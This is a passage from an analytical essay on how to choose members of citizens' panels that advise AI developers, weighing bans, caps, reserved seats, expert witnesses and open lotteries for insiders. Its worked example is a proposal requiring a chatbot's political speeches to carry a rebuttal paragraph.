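| Witness-only | No votes, but possibly much persuasion | High if the witnesses disagree | Moderate, since someone has to choose the witnesses | Poor on votes, better on being heard | Moderate |
| Open lottery | About 1% to 7% on average | Usually low | Hard, unless insiders accept in large numbers | Excludes nobody | Moderate |

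A developer can make any of these panels more effective by promising to respond to its recommendations. Under the OECD principles, whoever commissions a panel should commit publicly to responding to or acting on what it recommends. In Ireland, according to the Institute for Government, the government sets a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and must explain why it rejects the others. OpenAI has written that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, but that principle does not oblige it to explain why it rejects a recommendation. Promising to give reasons would probably increase uptake more than giving engineers a few seats on the panel.

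### Keeping people off the panel

A full ban leaves nobody to correct false technical claims, and it doesn't remove everyone who makes them. Guerrero points out that people who only pretend to know a subject can "pull rank" just as real experts can. On this panel, a man who once managed an office network might announce that a chatbot cannot recognise a political request, and no engineer would be there to correct him.

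The best defence of the full ban is that it guarantees insiders get no influence from membership, whatever the weight $w$ is. Nobody has measured how far lay members defer to AI engineers. If the true weight were 10, three engineers would hold 24% of the influence, and the organisers might never find out.

That guarantee depends on the screening, which outsiders can't easily check. The OECD principles would let organisers name the members only after the process ends, and only if the members consent. Involve compares this protection to a juror's. Anonymity shields members from lobbying, but it also stops a journalist from discovering that member 62 works for the developer. Organisers could publish how many members work for each kind of employer, without naming them.

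A ban on narrow interests would allow most university researchers on the panel but remove the developer's staff. On this question, it should also remove people with a political stake. A consultant who sells AI-written campaign speeches could lose business if each speech came with a rebuttal, and a candidate may care even more. DemocracyNext's advice to exclude elected politicians would remove a sitting member of parliament but not the consultant.

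Critics can reply that money is the smaller problem. This rule would admit an academic who thinks chatbots should give their opinions, and she may push as hard as any shareholder. But nearly everyone has a broad interest in a political question, including the retired teacher who has voted for one party all her life, and removing people with strong convictions would leave an unrepresentative sample of the public. The case for treating money differently rests partly on appearances. Guerrero notes that people may stop accepting the verdicts of a jury they see as biased by personal ties, even when the verdicts are sound. They might likewise reject the decisions of a panel that included the developer's shareholders.

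### Rationing the seats

A cap of three insiders on a panel of 100 can mean that insiders get at most three seats or that three seats are reserved for them. If insiders make up 0.5% of adults and accept invitations as often as anyone else, a lottery will almost never select more than three, so a maximum would rarely matter. If they are five times as likely to accept, it will select more than three about a quarter of the time. Reserving three seats guarantees some technical knowledge but gives insiders six times their share of the population.

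DemocracyNext warns against inviting some members by a separate route, because they may feel that they are there only to speak for a group. An engineer in a reserved seat could easily become "the AI person" at her table, which would increase the influence that the cap is supposed to limit. Guerrero imagines his interested experts serving as ordinary members picked at random, with no special status as experts. He suggests that courts might consider oversampling people with relevant experience, but doesn't develop the idea. Organisers who need the knowledge could follow him by sending extra invitations to insiders and then drawing everyone from the same final lottery, so that no seat is reserved for an insider.

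Who fills reserved seats also matters. Parties chose the politicians for the Irish convention, and in one party, Fine Gael, the whip picked from members who volunteered. Farrell and colleagues tested whether this let in politicians with an agenda. On a scale where higher scores meant more conservative views, 13 politicians on the convention averaged 4.2, against 5.0 for 69 elected politicians who were not on it. That gap could easily be due to chance. Politicians could send substitutes, and the gap was wider when based on who actually attended, but it still fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The evidence is thin, but the risk is clear. If AI companies nominated three engineers, they would be unlikely to choose the three who most wanted the rebuttal paragraph. A lottery among qualified insiders, with no substitutes, avoids this risk.

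Facilitators can also limit insiders' influence directly. Farrell and colleagues observed that the Irish politicians tended to reach the microphone first in the public sessions. Taking questions from lay members before insiders would require no extra resources.

A lay majority rule prevents insiders from outvoting the lay members when the lay members all agree, but the danger on this panel is that they split. With 49 insiders and 51 lay members, equal weight and no deference to insiders, the proposal would get 45% support and fail, although most of the public wants it. With 33 insiders and equal weight, it would pass with only 50.1%, so almost any deference would defeat it. Forty-nine seats would also give insiders 98 times their share of the population.

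Supporters of the rule can argue that a developer is more likely to adopt a proposal its own engineers helped write, and that a modest reform that gets adopted is better than a stronger one that doesn't. This argument has some merit when the insiders improve the wording or find a cheaper way to do what the public wants. It has much less when they vote the proposal down, because the developer is then adopting its own preference under a public panel's name.

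### Witnesses and the open lottery

The political scientist Baobao Zhang, in *Community Perspective*, describes plans for a US assembly on AI risk in which experts serve only as witnesses. They write short memos for the members, give presentations and take questions. Members don't have to pass a test before voting, but surveys before and after the assembly measure whether they learned about AI. A developer's panel could copy these surveys cheaply. They would show whether the teaching worked, but not whether members also adopted the teachers' preferences.

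Taking away insiders' votes has a small effect. On a panel of 100 lay members, the proposal starts with 60 votes and needs 51, so insiders appearing as witnesses must change ten members' minds to defeat it. If ten insiders sat on the panel as members, the proposal would start with 57 votes and they would have to change seven, three fewer than under the voting ban. Most of the protection in a witness-only rule comes from having everyone hear the same claim and letting an opposing witness answer it.

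The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) argues that a panel can handle a technical subject without technical members, because randomly selected groups have a record of good decisions in highly technical fields when they can question experts. It cites Sciencewise, a publicly funded British body. The argument is plausible for the political speech question, where lay members need a handful of facts and can ask for them. It would be less convincing for a proposal that required constant technical judgement during drafting.

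An open lottery has the opposite weakness, since it can let in the people with most to gain, such as the developer's own policy director. A single seat matters little on a panel of 100, but insiders might coordinate. DemocracyNext says panel organisers often send 10,000 to 30,000 invitations. Suppose they send 20,000, of which about 100 reach insiders. If every invited insider accepts, along with one in 20 of the other recipients, insiders will make up 100 of 1,095 volunteers and win about nine seats. At a weight of 3, that would give them 23% of the influence, not enough to defeat the proposal on average. But if only one in 50 of the others accepts, the insiders will win about 20 seats, and the proposal will fail.

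So the lottery resists an organised effort only when many other people want to take part. An occupation quota in the final draw removes this problem without barring anyone. The lottery's defenders can add that its openness is an asset. FIDE's *Organising a Democratic Lottery* argues that people outside an assembly trust it more when they see ordinary people from all parts of society on it, and that varied groups decide better than uniform ones. FIDE promotes such lotteries, so it can be expected to favour them, but one or two engineers among 100 members would hardly change the impression that the panel is made up of ordinary people.

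### Matching the rule to the task

All six rules assume the panel has one job. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four jobs that people often lump together as AI governance. Assemblies are well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether an institution acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialised knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. They also cannot choose a response during an emergency, but they can set limits on it beforehand.

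Suppose the proposal passes, and a week before an election the chatbot starts leaving out the opposing argument whenever a user asks for a speech praising a particular candidate. No panel could meet in time, so engineers would have to find the cause and the developer would have to decide whether to switch off all political speeches. The panel could have decided in advance that the developer may suspend them for everyone for up to ten days, but not for one party only. After the election, a panel could check whether the developer had stayed within those limits.

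Xiyue discusses what assemblies should do, not who should sit on them, but each job calls for a different membership rule. Diagnosis needs insiders, so excluding them would make no sense. When a panel states values, a few insiders chosen by lottery do little harm, and witnesses can supply most of the facts. Setting emergency limits requires more technical help, because lay members may not know which failures are possible or how fast an engineer can reverse a change. A strict ban on members with narrow interests matters most in the review, where the developer's employees would otherwise be judging their own employer. The panel should call engineers who worked on the fault as witnesses and question them closely.

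In practice, technical and value questions overlap. Whether a missing paragraph counts as an incident depends partly on how much political imbalance people will tolerate. If the engineers decide that alone, they can keep awkward questions away from the panel by labelling them technical. The panel can limit this by setting the trigger in advance, for example by requiring a public notice if the chatbot omits the opposing argument in more than 1% of test requests, or twice as often for one party as for another. Engineers would still run the tests, so the reviewers would need an outside specialist to check their work.

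Xiyue gives reasoning but no trial, and the essay's one case, the French climate convention, illustrates only the job of stating values. The convention started from an emissions target and turned it into policy proposals. It did not have to investigate a fault or judge an official's conduct in a crisis, so we can still only guess how well a lay panel would review an AI company.
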